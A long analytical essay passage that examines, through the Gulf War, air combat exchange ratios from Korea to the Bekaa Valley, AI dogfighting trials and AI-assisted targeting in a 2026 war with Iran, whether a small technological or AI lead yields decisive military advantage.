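He doesn't think this happened because bombing destroyed Iraq's tanks, since too many survived and fought. Air strikes destroyed less than 24% of the Republican Guard's tanks, and at least 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles resisted VII Corps. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At the same rate, those 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed 160 coalition vehicles, four times the roughly 40 that the coalition lost.

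Better tanks don't explain it either. The US Marines fought mostly in M60A1s, 1960s tanks that lacked the Abrams' gun and armour, and few of them had thermal sights. But the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army. *High Tech Weapons in Desert Storm Hype or Reality*, from POGO, an American group that investigates government waste, also reports that the old M60A1s "handily destroyed" Iraqi T-72s. This fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's argument, since the Marines had nothing like a 20-year lead, at least in tanks.

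Biddle adds that at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, an opposing force with simulated T-72s almost always beats visiting units with the Abrams. That force practises on the same ground all year, so it is better than any ordinary enemy, but its wins show that an Abrams can lose to an older tank.

The coalition's main battles against the Republican Guard were frontal attacks on prepared positions, sometimes without a local advantage in numbers. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade destroyed an Iraqi brigade of roughly equal size without losing a soldier. The coalition's numbers and its wide sweep around the Iraqi flank, which some writers credit for the victory, do not fully explain these results.

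Biddle accepts that the Iraqis fought badly, but so did other defeated armies. The Israelis in 1967 and the British against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 were also far more skilled than their enemies, yet their loss rates were at least ten times higher than the coalition's.

### Fighting the battle again

Biddle's own explanation is that advanced weapons made ordinary mistakes catastrophic. He tested it with Janus, a US Army combat simulation, by changing two Iraqi errors (the piles of sand and the lack of warning) and two American advantages (thermal sights and control of the air). The simulation represented control of the air mainly by keeping Iraqi crews out of their vehicles. He also simulated the American formation arriving strung out over 30 kilometres.

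| Iraqi tanks | Iraqi warning | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind sand piles | None | Thermal sights and air (as in the real battle) | 2 |
| Behind sand piles | Yes | Thermal sights and air | About 2 |
| Dug in | None | Thermal sights and air | 5 |
| Dug in | Yes | Thermal sights and air | Almost 50 |
| Behind sand piles | None | Air only | 16 |
| Behind sand piles | Yes | Air only | 39 |
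| Behind sand piles | None | Neither | 40 |
| Behind sand piles | None | Both, but strung out | More than 25 |

In the simulation, having the Iraqis dig in raises American losses from two vehicles to five, and giving them a warning instead leaves American losses at two. Both together raise American losses to almost 50 vehicles, more than 70% of the force, whereas adding or multiplying the separate effects would predict only five. Iraqi losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30, and the exchange ratio drops from 43 to 0.6. The Americans could win with few losses either by shooting exposed tanks from far away or by catching crews outside their vehicles, so the Iraqis had to block both.

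A properly dug tank position is a ramp. The tank waits at the bottom with only the commander's hatch above ground, and drives up to shoot when the commander sees a target. In a sandstorm he can't see anything at long range, so the tank stays down, where the Americans can't find it with their thermal sights. Both sides then start shooting at close range, where the Americans' better sights hardly matter.

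The value of the sights also depends on which errors the enemy makes. Taking the sights away increases American losses by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis make both errors. It increases them by about 37 when the Iraqis have a warning but remain behind their sand piles, because the Americans can no longer rely on surprise.

The figure of almost 50 deserves some caution. Janus gives every crew American standards of gunnery and maintenance unless the user changes them, so the simulated Iraqis who inflict these losses are as skilled as Americans in both. In the Army's own runs, the Iraqi tanks were in shallower holes that left their turrets exposed, and American losses were much closer to those in Biddle's runs with one Iraqi error left uncorrected. Biddle also kept the American vehicles on their historical routes. McMaster told him that he would have used the same plan, but a commander who was losing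 most of his vehicles would presumably stop and call for help.

The Iraqis were bad at what Biddle calls force employment, the way an army uses the people and weapons it has. For a defender, this includes digging in, hiding, posting scouts and making tanks, infantry and artillery work together. For an attacker, it includes keeping formation through a long march and finding the enemy's mistakes in time to exploit them. Most forecasts of wars count weapons and compare their specifications but leave out force employment.

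Poor force employment has become more dangerous as weapons have improved. A badly hidden defender could often survive against men on foot with machine guns that were effective at less than 100 metres, but not against tanks that hit at 3,000 metres. Biddle therefore expects new technology to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but to make little difference between armies of similar skill.

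### The case for air power, and for better tanks

Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, credited the victory "in large measure to the extraordinary effectiveness of airpower", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Semifinal Verdict* (1992). Replying to Biddle, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts made the stronger claim that bombing had blinded and pinned down about fifty Iraqi divisions before the ground war, and that the units that survived to fight were irrelevant to the outcome.

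Biddle answers that the Iraqis could still move about five divisions into VII Corps' path after the ground war began. He also points out that they had fought just as clumsily against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air, so the bombing can't have caused their lack of skill.

Biddle's case is weaker for the conscripts on the border, who surrendered in large numbers. An unsigned blog post, *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), makes the reasonable point that the Iraqi front collapsed where the bombing had been heaviest. Biddle suspects these men never wanted to fight. Heavy bombing and unwillingness to fight would both lead to mass surrender, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

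Thomas Keaney, another critic, objected that 73 Easting was unusual because the Iraqis had rarely massed for a proper defence. The battle involved only about 100 of the 1,200 armoured vehicles blocking VII Corps. But Biddle notes that the corps' other battles against this force were just as one-sided.

The political scientist Daryl Press thought that either technology or skill alone would have been enough. His evidence for skill was Burqan, where Marines with old equipment defeated an Iraqi attack without loss, and his evidence for technology was Wadi Al Batin, where the Abrams won at close range. Biddle replies that defending, as the Marines did at Burqan, is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored no more than 11 hits from point-blank range, so the battle hardly shows what the Abrams could do against skilled gunners. The Iraqis could penetrate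 the Abrams's thin side and rear armour, and he says this is where they knocked out the four tanks missing from the Army's count.

In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press (2001) concludes from the four days of ground fighting that bombing was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. He gives more weight to American and British ground troops, who were far better trained and equipped than the Iraqis, and to Iraq's poor timing in invading Kuwait.

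Much of this dispute comes from asking different questions. Biddle asks why so few coalition soldiers died, and Press asks why the coalition won so easily. For a decisive military advantage, Press's question matters more, because the winner only has to keep its losses acceptable, not at a record low. Every published prewar forecast of coalition casualties was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten, and the coalition still attacked. Ten times as many deaths, about 2,400, would probably still have counted as a decisive victory, so technology may have kept coalition deaths low without being the reason the coalition won.

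### What a smaller edge would have done

Biddle goes further in his 1997 commentary, where he suspects that the result would have been quite similar if the Iraqis had used American equipment with the same lack of skill. This is a guess that he did not test by simulation. If he is right, the Gulf War shows how deadly modern weapons are to a careless army, but we can learn little from it about the value of having better weapons than the enemy.

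A small edge could still matter. Suppose both sides have thermal sights, but one side can see 2,200 metres and the other 2,000. If they close at 20 kilometres an hour, the side that sees farther has 36 seconds in which only it can shoot. At 73 Easting, one Abrams destroyed three vehicles with three shots in less than ten seconds, so 36 seconds could be enough to win a fight against tanks standing in the open. The extra 200 metres give almost no advantage against tanks that are properly dug in.

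The same edge can produce a rout or a costly defeat, depending on how the enemy behaves, and the side that has the edge may not know which to expect. Before the 1991 war, some official projections reportedly overestimated coalition casualties by a factor of more than 200, even though officials had spent months studying Iraq's army, which had just fought an eight-year war. The overestimate did not harm the coalition, but a government that underestimated its casualties against a skilled rival could start a war it would lose.

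AI might also improve skill itself, for example by reminding a commander that his scouts have missed a check-in. In Biddle's simulations, correcting one of two Iraqi errors leaves American losses at five vehicles or fewer, but correcting both raises them to almost 50. This threshold effect favours a defender who is already skilled. An army like Iraq's in 1991 would have had to fix its gunnery, maintenance and much else before coming near that threshold.

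The war is weak evidence about rivals whose technology is only months apart because the coalition had almost every advantage at once, many of them large. It controlled the air, had more troops in the theatre and trained them far better. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon acknowledged in its report that the coalition also had six months to prepare, nearly unanimous international support and a barren battlefield that suited American weapons. Biddle thinks the coalition could have won with few losses on other terrain too, but only against an enemy as unskilled as Iraq.

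The war supports at most the final step of Aschenbrenner's argument, that a lead of decades in military technology brings victory. It is not evidence for his forecast that superintelligence would turn a short lead into one of decades. Even the final step assumes an opponent who leaves his tanks in the open, and Iraq's ground forces had only 100 hours to learn from their mistakes. Rivals a few months apart in AI would start with similar weapons, and each would have had years to study how the other fights.

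## Air combat exchange ratios, from Vietnam to AI pilots

Air combat has produced some of the most lopsided results in modern war. In June 1982, Israeli pilots shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon and lost none of their own in air-to-air fighting. Such results seem to show that small edges can be decisive, since opposing fighters often have similar specifications. In 2020, an AI program beat an experienced American fighter pilot in all five of their simulated fights, but it is unclear how much such scores reveal about war.

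Surprise explains much of the lopsidedness in exchange ratios. A single missile can destroy a fighter, and a pilot who doesn't know an enemy is behind him won't try to escape. During the Vietnam War, an official American study called Red Baron examined fights with MiGs, the Soviet-built fighters that North Vietnam flew. It found that reaching a position of advantage first was the most important factor in success, according to *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020).

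Suppose that whichever side sees the other first gets one free shot, that both sides shoot equally well, and that the fight then ends. A side that sees first in 60% of encounters has an exchange ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 95% it is 19. Going from 90% to 95% therefore more than doubles the ratio, while going from 50% to 55% raises it only from 1 to 1.2. A very high ratio is a sign that one side nearly always shoots first, and the further ahead that side is, the more a small extra gain raises the ratio.

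Experience can widen the gap further. American research from the period found that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions. A losing side has to replace its dead veterans with novices, so its losses can accelerate even if its aircraft stay the same, an effect that Lanchester's equations leave out.

### Korea and the shrinking ratio

The best-known ratio in air combat comes from the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, when the American F-86 Sabre supposedly shot down ten MiG-15s for every Sabre lost. The two jets were roughly equal. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* traces how historians have since lowered the figure. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* still gives about eight to one. Michael Hankins, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, considers five or six to one reasonable, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the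 Early Jet Age*. Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, who trust supply records more than pilots' claims, estimate 5.8 to one. Thomas McKelvey Cleaver puts it between 1.1 and 1.5 to one.

Both the kills and the losses in the ratio are in doubt. Sabre pilots claimed 800 MiGs, according to the blog Weapons and Warfare. The blog reports that the Soviets lost 309 MiGs to Sabres according to Soviet sources, the Chinese lost 224 according to their archives, and North Korea lost at least 100 by a defector's guess, for a total of about 633. The US Air Force lost 224 Sabres but attributed only 110 of those losses to the enemy, which the Russian historian Igor Seidov finds suspiciously low.

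With 800 MiGs and 110 Sabres, the ratio is 7.3. Using the admitted MiG losses lowers it to 5.8, and then also counting every lost Sabre as a combat loss lowers it to 2.8. The uncertainty about American losses therefore matters more than that about MiG losses. Cleaver's range is hard to reconcile with these figures, because even at 1.5 to one, 224 Sabres would correspond to only 336 MiGs, far fewer than the 533 that Soviet and Chinese sources admit. If the blog reported the archives correctly, a ratio between three and six to one seems more likely than either extreme.

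Claims ran high partly because commanders measured success by the number of kills. By 1952, according to Cleaver, the Air Force accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even if the MiG hadn't visibly exploded or gone down. But a Soviet ace remembered MiGs returning with forty or fifty bullet holes. A Sabre that made it back to base but never flew again did not count as a combat loss.

Even an accurate overall ratio would average over large differences between opponents. Dildy and Thompson estimate that Sabres shot down 1.4 MiGs for each Sabre lost against two elite Soviet divisions, but about nine against everyone else. Together with their overall ratio of 5.8 to one, this implies that the elite divisions inflicted about 42% of Sabre losses but suffered only about 10% of MiG losses, although they flew the same type of aircraft as the other MiG pilots.

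Skill was probably the main reason, but other things changed too. In early 1952, the Soviet Union replaced the elite divisions with inexperienced ones and left no veterans behind to teach them. Almost half of the new divisions' losses from January to August came during take-off or landing, when American pilots ambushed their aircraft much as Allied pilots had ambushed the Me 262. Later in the war, the Americans also had many more Sabres.

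The inflated ratio led John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot who had flown Sabres in Korea, to ask how an aircraft no better than its opponent could win ten to one. He decided that the Sabre's bubble canopy and hydraulic controls let its pilots observe, decide and act faster than the enemy, and this became the most prominent example for his influential theory of decision cycles. Robinson thinks the anomaly mostly disappears once the ratio is corrected. Quick decisions may still win fights, but the margin Boyd attributed to two modest design features was mostly propaganda.

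### Vietnam before and after Topgun

Between 1965 and 1968, the United States shot down 118 MiGs over North Vietnam and lost 55 aircraft to them, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. But toward the end of that period, from August 1967 to February 1968, American fighters shot down only five MiG-21s, the best North Vietnamese fighter, while MiG-21s shot down 18 American aircraft. Ground controllers guided the MiG-21s in at low altitude, beneath American radar. The MiGs then climbed behind the American formation, made one fast pass and left.

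American missiles were a large part of the problem. The F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter, originally carried no gun because planners expected to fight with missiles from a distance. Operational tests had predicted that the radar-guided Sparrow would hit 71% of the time and the heat-seeking Sidewinder 65%. In combat up to 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows for about 27 kills, or 8%, and about 15% of the Sidewinders scored. Overall, the Americans fired nearly 600 missiles and made one kill for every ten, according to War on the Rocks.

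According to Angevine, the tests were so wrong because nearly all of the targets were drones flying straight at high altitude, many of them with artificially strong radar reflections, while a North Vietnamese pilot could be turning hard at low altitude. Technicians also handled the missiles with unusual care, and the testers blamed every miss on poor maintenance or a badly run test.

In 1968, the US Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out what had gone wrong and to make its fighters three times as effective. He found no single cause. He wrote at length about the missiles, but in a small section of his report he recommended a school for air combat. The Navy opened the school, known as Topgun, within months. Experienced pilots taught the students to fight aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance, and to use the Sidewinder instead of the unreliable Sparrow. By mid-1972, more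 than 200 naval aviators had taken the course and returned to the fleet.

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968 and resumed in 1972, so there are air combat results from before and after the pause. The Air Force is a rough comparison for the Navy because it also flew the Phantom but changed its training much less.

| Service and period | MiGs shot down | Own aircraft lost | Exchange ratio |
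|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, October 1967 to October 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Air Force, October 1967 to March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 |
| Navy, January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Air Force, January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 |

The Navy's ratio rose eightfold, while the Air Force's rose by a factor of less than two from its low point in 1967 and 1968. If the Navy's real chances had stayed the same, luck would produce a shift this large about 2% of the time, so some real improvement is likely. Its size is much less certain, because one more loss would have reduced the Navy's ratio from 12 to eight, and one fewer would have raised it to 24. If each shoot-down is independent of the others, a record of 24 kills to two losses is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about three to about 100.

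Better missiles also contributed. The Navy fired its new Sidewinder, the AIM-9G, 50 times for 23 kills, or 46%. The Air Force's own version scored four kills in 31 attempted launches, or 13%. At the Air Force's rate, the Navy's 50 missiles would have scored about six kills, and its exchange ratio would have fallen from 12 to less than four. But this calculation overstates the missile's effect, because Topgun taught pilots when and from where to fire, which also raises the hit rate.

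Information about where the enemy was also mattered. Navy controllers, who had trained extensively to direct fighters, tracked the MiGs by radar from ships off the coast. In the summer of 1972, the Air Force opened a centre called Teaball, which combined radar data with intercepted enemy radio traffic and warned pilots where the MiGs were. The Air Force's exchange ratio then rose to almost four, which, given the year's totals, implies that it had been only about 1.4 earlier that year. The Air Force lost six more aircraft to MiGs after Teaball opened, at least three of them when the system wasn't working, often because of an unreliable radio relay.

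Personnel policy made the Air Force and Navy harder to compare. The Air Force decided that no pilot should have to serve a second tour until every pilot had served one, so the average experience of its fighter pilots over North Vietnam fell from more than 500 hours in their aircraft to 240. The Navy kept sending back the same small group of pilots. The services also flew different routes, and according to HistoryNet, geography significantly affected tactics and results. HistoryNet also warns against comparing Vietnam with Korea, because the Korean ratio counts only Sabres, which were mostly hunting for MiGs. A fair comparison would include only the Phantoms that flew patrols against MiGs.

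Angevine concludes that training was the key difference. In interviews after the war, Air Force crews also named it as the first reason for the Navy's success. That seems right, though we can't tell from the evidence whether training doubled or quadrupled the Navy's ratio. Either way, a school and a better missile greatly improved the Navy's results without a new generation of aircraft.

This took years, which is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to exploit a short lead. Both services noticed the problem within months of the first air battles in 1965, but the Navy didn't use its solution in combat until 1972. The Air Force was even slower, although the Navy was willing to share. It asked for the Navy's better Sidewinder but found that the missile didn't fit Air Force launchers and electronics. It also kept flying an outdated four-aircraft formation, in part because officers associated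 the two-aircraft formation with the Navy. A lead can apparently last for years because the side that is behind is slow to copy.

The Navy's 12-to-one exchange ratio did not win the war. It came in the last year of American combat operations and affected only a small part of a conflict fought mostly on the ground.

### The Bekaa Valley, June 1982

Israel's victory over Syria in the Bekaa Valley, in eastern Lebanon, grew out of its early losses in the 1973 war. In the first three days of that war, Israel lost 50 aircraft, many to Soviet-made surface-to-air missiles, in about 1,220 flights. By the time Syria moved missile batteries into the valley in April 1981, Israel had spent years looking for a way to counter such missiles.

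*The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988) reconstructs the operation from open sources. Israeli drones photographed the Syrian batteries and recorded their radar signals long before the attack. The Syrians made this easy by leaving their main missile system, the mobile SA-6, dug in at the same sites for over a year, and by practising so often with their radars on that Israel learned the exact frequencies. Israeli pilots rehearsed against dummy sites in the Negev desert. Israel also held repeated exercises near the border, and its enemies had stopped reacting to them by the time it invaded Lebanon, on what would have been the ninth exercise.

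On the afternoon of 9 June, Israel sent decoy drones toward the Syrian batteries from the direction of the sun. The drones looked like attacking aircraft on radar, and the glare hampered the Syrians' optical sights, which left the crews more dependent on radar. The Syrians fired most of their ready missiles at the decoys. While they were reloading, Israel jammed their radars, shelled the sites with artillery that drones helped to aim, and launched missiles that home in on radar signals. Aircraft then bombed what was left. Without radar, the remaining Syrian missiles had little chance of hitting a manoeuvring aircraft.

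Syria had called its fighters home before the attack so that its missile crews could shoot at anything in the air. When it sent the fighters back about 20 minutes later, Israel watched them take off through drones. The crew of an E-2C radar plane could track them up to 250 miles away and directed Israeli fighters toward them. Israel also jammed the radio link between the Syrian pilots and the ground controllers they had trained to rely on. Witnesses on the ground saw some of the pilots flying in figures of eight.

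The Israeli F-15s and F-16s approached from the side, because the MiGs' warning equipment detected radar-guided missile attacks only from the front or rear. The Israelis' newest heat-seeking missiles could lock on from any direction, while the Syrians had to get behind a target to shoot. As a result, Israeli pilots usually fired first, and the Syrians often never fired at all.

David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force, describes the fighting in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002). He sent in only four fighters at a time because he was more worried about his pilots shooting each other than about letting some MiGs escape. Each fight lasted one or two minutes, and about 26 MiGs went down in the first half hour.

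Accounts of the totals differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Clary says Israel destroyed 17 of 19 missile sites in ten minutes, while Ivry claims all 19 in two hours. Ivry counts 82 Syrian aircraft shot down by the ceasefire on 11 June, and Clary counts 85 for the whole operation. The CIA's *Israel-Lebanon* (1983), a set of briefing notes, lists 40 kills by F-15s and 43 by F-16s. *Airpower in 20th Century* gives a total of about 90. Seale's newspaper report, *How U.S. plane helped Israel win a war*, puts Syria's losses at an estimated 108 and reports that an American radar plane secretly helped direct the battle.

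All of these sources agree that Israel lost no aircraft in air-to-air combat, though the CIA counts two attack aircraft lost in the war. Ivry said that the lack of air-to-air losses was "mainly luck", given how crowded the sky was. He may be right, even if Israel's advantage was very large, because an air force with a true ratio of 40 to one would reach 82 victories without a loss about 13% of the time.

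Sources disagree about whether Israel also had more aircraft. The CIA called fighter numbers "fairly balanced", but Clary writes that Israel had superior numbers throughout. Both could be true if the air forces were similar in size but Israel outnumbered the Syrians where they met, as it had planned.

Israel had a large edge, with newer fighters, better missiles, an airborne radar and years of preparation. But the battle also shows a threshold effect. Syrian pilots depended on a radio link to their controllers, and once Israel could jam it, they could no longer do most of what they had trained to do. A modest improvement in jamming can have a very large effect against an enemy that depends on such a link, though it would have much less against pilots who had practised fighting without their controllers.

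The CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984) gives another reason for caution: "major lessons are not normally drawn from minor wars". It attributes Israel's advantage mainly to leadership, training, motivation and command, and says Israel also made better use of its weapons. It expected Israel to keep its lead over the next five years and probably widen it, because Israel's greater effectiveness, better weapons and advanced command and intelligence systems would offset most Syrian improvements. Syria blamed its defeat on its Soviet weapons instead of how it used them, which suggested it wasn't properly addressing its problems.

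The victory in the air did not settle the war. According to the same memorandum, Israel failed to install a friendly government in Lebanon, and Syria soon recovered its political position there. Syria's defence minister decided that the next war would be fought from surface to surface. Ivry says that Syria and Iraq then began buying Scud ballistic missiles, which Israeli fighters could not shoot down in air-to-air combat.

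### AI pilots in simulators and in the air

In August 2020, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated aircraft. The winning program, from a small contractor called Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final. The pilot was an instructor and a graduate of the Air Force's highly selective weapons course.

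Five fights are a small sample, since a program that won only 70% of its fights would still win all five about 17% of the time. But the way Banger lost suggests a larger gap. The Center for Public Integrity reports that he had watched the program's earlier fights and tried evasive manoeuvres, yet never fired a shot. Heron's program had 213 kills and 16 losses against the other programs, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Fortune (2020) notes that the program aimed its gun more accurately than the human during high-speed turns.

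The conditions helped the program. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick, so he couldn't feel the forces that pilots use in a real aircraft. More importantly, as C4ISRNET notes, the program had perfect information. It didn't have to find its opponent or work out from a glimpse which way he was turning. The Red Baron study had found that getting into position first mattered most in Vietnam, often because the victim didn't see the attacker. The trial removed the chance of surprise and measured only the fight that follows.

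DARPA officials acknowledged these limits. The colonel in charge said that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone", and Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that officials thought AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over control in combat. DARPA (2020) planned to move the programs to real aircraft next.

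In April 2024, DARPA and the US Air Force announced that AI programs had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, in close-range practice fights against a crewed F-16 the previous September. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, and the safety pilots didn't have to take over during the dogfights. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which is very quick for a military aircraft. The human opponent could resist, but nobody fired real weapons, and officials refused to say who won. The announcement is therefore good evidence that AI can fly a dogfight safely, but the public can't work out an exchange ratio from it.

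Most modern air forces prefer to shoot from far away. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI program called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter, in mock combat beyond visual range. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to shoot. In the last of the three flights, the opponent was a real, crewed Gripen D. The companies did not publish an exchange ratio for these flights either.

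Uncrewed fighters have also begun firing real missiles. In late November 2025, the Turkish company Baykar announced that its Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile. In December, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed with the Australian air force, destroyed a target drone with an American AIM-120 missile. A crewed fighter supplied targeting data to the MQ-28, and an operator aboard an airborne radar aircraft authorised the shot. In both tests, the target couldn't shoot back. The tests show that the aircraft, radar and missile work together, but winning an air battle requires much more.

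AI has also learned some of the tactics Israel used in the Bekaa Valley. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained programs to attack missile sites in a highly simplified simulation. The programs learned to coordinate strike aircraft with jammers and decoys. But real attacks on air defences are rare, and nearly all the recorded ones succeeded, so there is very little data on failed attacks. Zhang and colleagues were unsure how much computing power training for realistic battles with dozens of aircraft and missile batteries would take.

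AI pilots would change one of the mechanisms behind lopsided exchange ratios, which is the loss of skill as pilots are lost. When an air force with human pilots loses an aircraft, it often loses the pilot's experience too, and training is slow. The Navy needed more than three years to put some 200 aviators through Topgun. An air force with AI pilots loses only the aircraft, and it can copy its best program into all the others. Losses would no longer make it less skilled, so the weaker side would be less likely to collapse. The stronger side could spread its improvements just as quickly. However, if every copy has the same weakness, an enemy who finds it can use it against the whole fleet.

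### What a trial ratio can predict

American missile tests overestimated the Sparrow's hit rate in Vietnam almost ninefold and the Sidewinder's more than fourfold, because the targets did nothing to avoid being hit. Topgun prepared naval aviators well by pitting them against experienced instructors who were trying to win. Aviators who later fought real MiGs said those fights had been "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". A trial is a better guide to war if the opponent is at least as good as the real enemy and has the same freedom to hide, jam and surprise.

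By this standard, the opponent in AlphaDogfight was good but had very little freedom. Suppose an AI pilot wins 93% of duels in which both sides know about each other, as Heron's program did against its rivals. Suppose also that only a fifth of real encounters are such duels, and that whichever side sees the other first wins the rest, with each side equally likely to do so. The AI pilot's side then wins about 59% of encounters, and its ratio of wins to losses falls from 13 in the trial to 1.4 in the war.

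Improving the program until it wins every duel would raise the ratio only to 1.5. If the AI side instead still wins 93% of duels but gets the first shot in 60% of the other encounters, the ratio rises to 2. The figures are invented, and skill in duels would matter more in a war with more close-range fighting. But they suggest that an AI lead is more likely to matter if it improves detection, as Teaball did, than if it only improves flying. Better detection depends on radio links and sensors, which a capable enemy will try to jam.

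A trial can also underestimate AI. Programs might coordinate twenty aircraft better than human pilots can, and a duel wouldn't show it. To measure the edge, a government would have to run many large exercises in which skilled humans try every tactic they know. It would probably keep the results secret, as the United States did with the score of the X-62A's fights. Its rival would then have to guess the size of the edge, and might discover only in battle that it had guessed wrong.

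## AI-assisted targeting and the speed of decisions

John Boyd, the Sabre pilot who puzzled over the Korean exchange ratio, divided every decision in combat into four steps. A pilot observes what is happening, orients himself by using his training and experience to work out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. His action changes the situation, so he starts again. Boyd thought that the side with the faster cycle could make the other side's decisions obsolete. If an army needs ten minutes to respond and its enemy changes the situation every five, the situation will have changed again before the army can act on its orders.

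Armed forces now apply this idea to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the result. Palantir makes the US military's main targeting software. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, claims that a system that shortens the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026).

### What a faster cycle is worth

Suppose a missile launcher parks for ten minutes on average and is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has been there. The length of its stay then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that it is still there after an attacker's cycle of t minutes is e^(−t/10).

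| Attacker's cycle | Chance that the launcher is still there | Effect of halving the cycle to this length |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 2% | |
| 20 minutes | 14% | 7.4 times the chance |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 5 minutes | 61% | 1.6 times |
| 2.5 minutes | 78% | 1.3 times |
| 1.25 minutes | 88% | 1.1 times |

Doubling the attacker's speed helps a great deal only while the cycle is long. Cutting the cycle from ten seconds to one raises the chance only from 98% to almost 100%. Each minute saved adds more percentage points when the cycle is already short, but a fast attacker has few minutes left to save. Most of the benefit Karp describes therefore comes from cutting the cycle from hours to a few minutes.

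The model also weakens the earlier example of a truck that always stops for exactly ten minutes, which an attacker with a nine-minute cycle can hit and one with an eleven-minute cycle can't. If the stops vary randomly around the same average, the attackers' chances are 41% and 33%, so the driver can remove the threshold just by being unpredictable. He can also make shorter stops. If he halves his average stay, the attacker has to halve his cycle to keep the same chance.

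The weapon's flight time also matters. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies about 15 kilometres a minute, so it needs 20 minutes to reach a launcher 300 kilometres away. Even if the decision were instant, there would be only a 14% chance that the launcher was still in place when the missile arrived. If an aircraft were already overhead and its bomb took one minute to fall, the chance would be 90%.

Speed also matters against targets that don't move, such as bunkers and factories, because faster planning lets the same staff prepare more strikes per day. Much of the 2026 air campaign against Iran consisted of strikes on such targets.

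### Maven in the war with Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite and drone images, radar data and intercepted signals on a single map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Image-recognition programs draw boxes around possible targets. An officer can select one, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Staff used to transfer this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven includes a language model from the AI company Anthropic, which can answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

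The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, so the first day's pace was about three times the average.

Maven's share of this is hard to determine. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The two comparisons may measure different things, since planners had months to prepare the 2003 attack. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's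 performance in the war.

Claims about staffing are even harder to check. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reproduces a bolder claim about Iran by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that 50 to 100 people needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets in 2003, while one person had now done the work for twice as many in two weeks. That would reduce the labour per target by a factor of at least 1,300, compared with about 100 in the exercises. Sankar sells the software, and neither figure is an independent count of the people who chose and checked targets in Iran.

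### Errors and human approval

Cooper says humans will always make the final decision about what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. That decision could involve a careful review or a quick click. If ten officers are on duty at all times and split 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each has about 14 minutes per target, provided they do nothing else. That may be enough time to look at a recent photograph, but probably not to find out who has used a building over the past ten years. More reviewers would allow more time per target, but the claimed savings come from having fewer people.

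Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, thinks the time for review is already far too short. He says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that mistakes will follow. Klare describes a related worry, "automation bias", which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The reported death toll ranges from 156 to more than 170, most of them children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. The school had been inside the compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command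 had used outdated intelligence to produce the coordinates.

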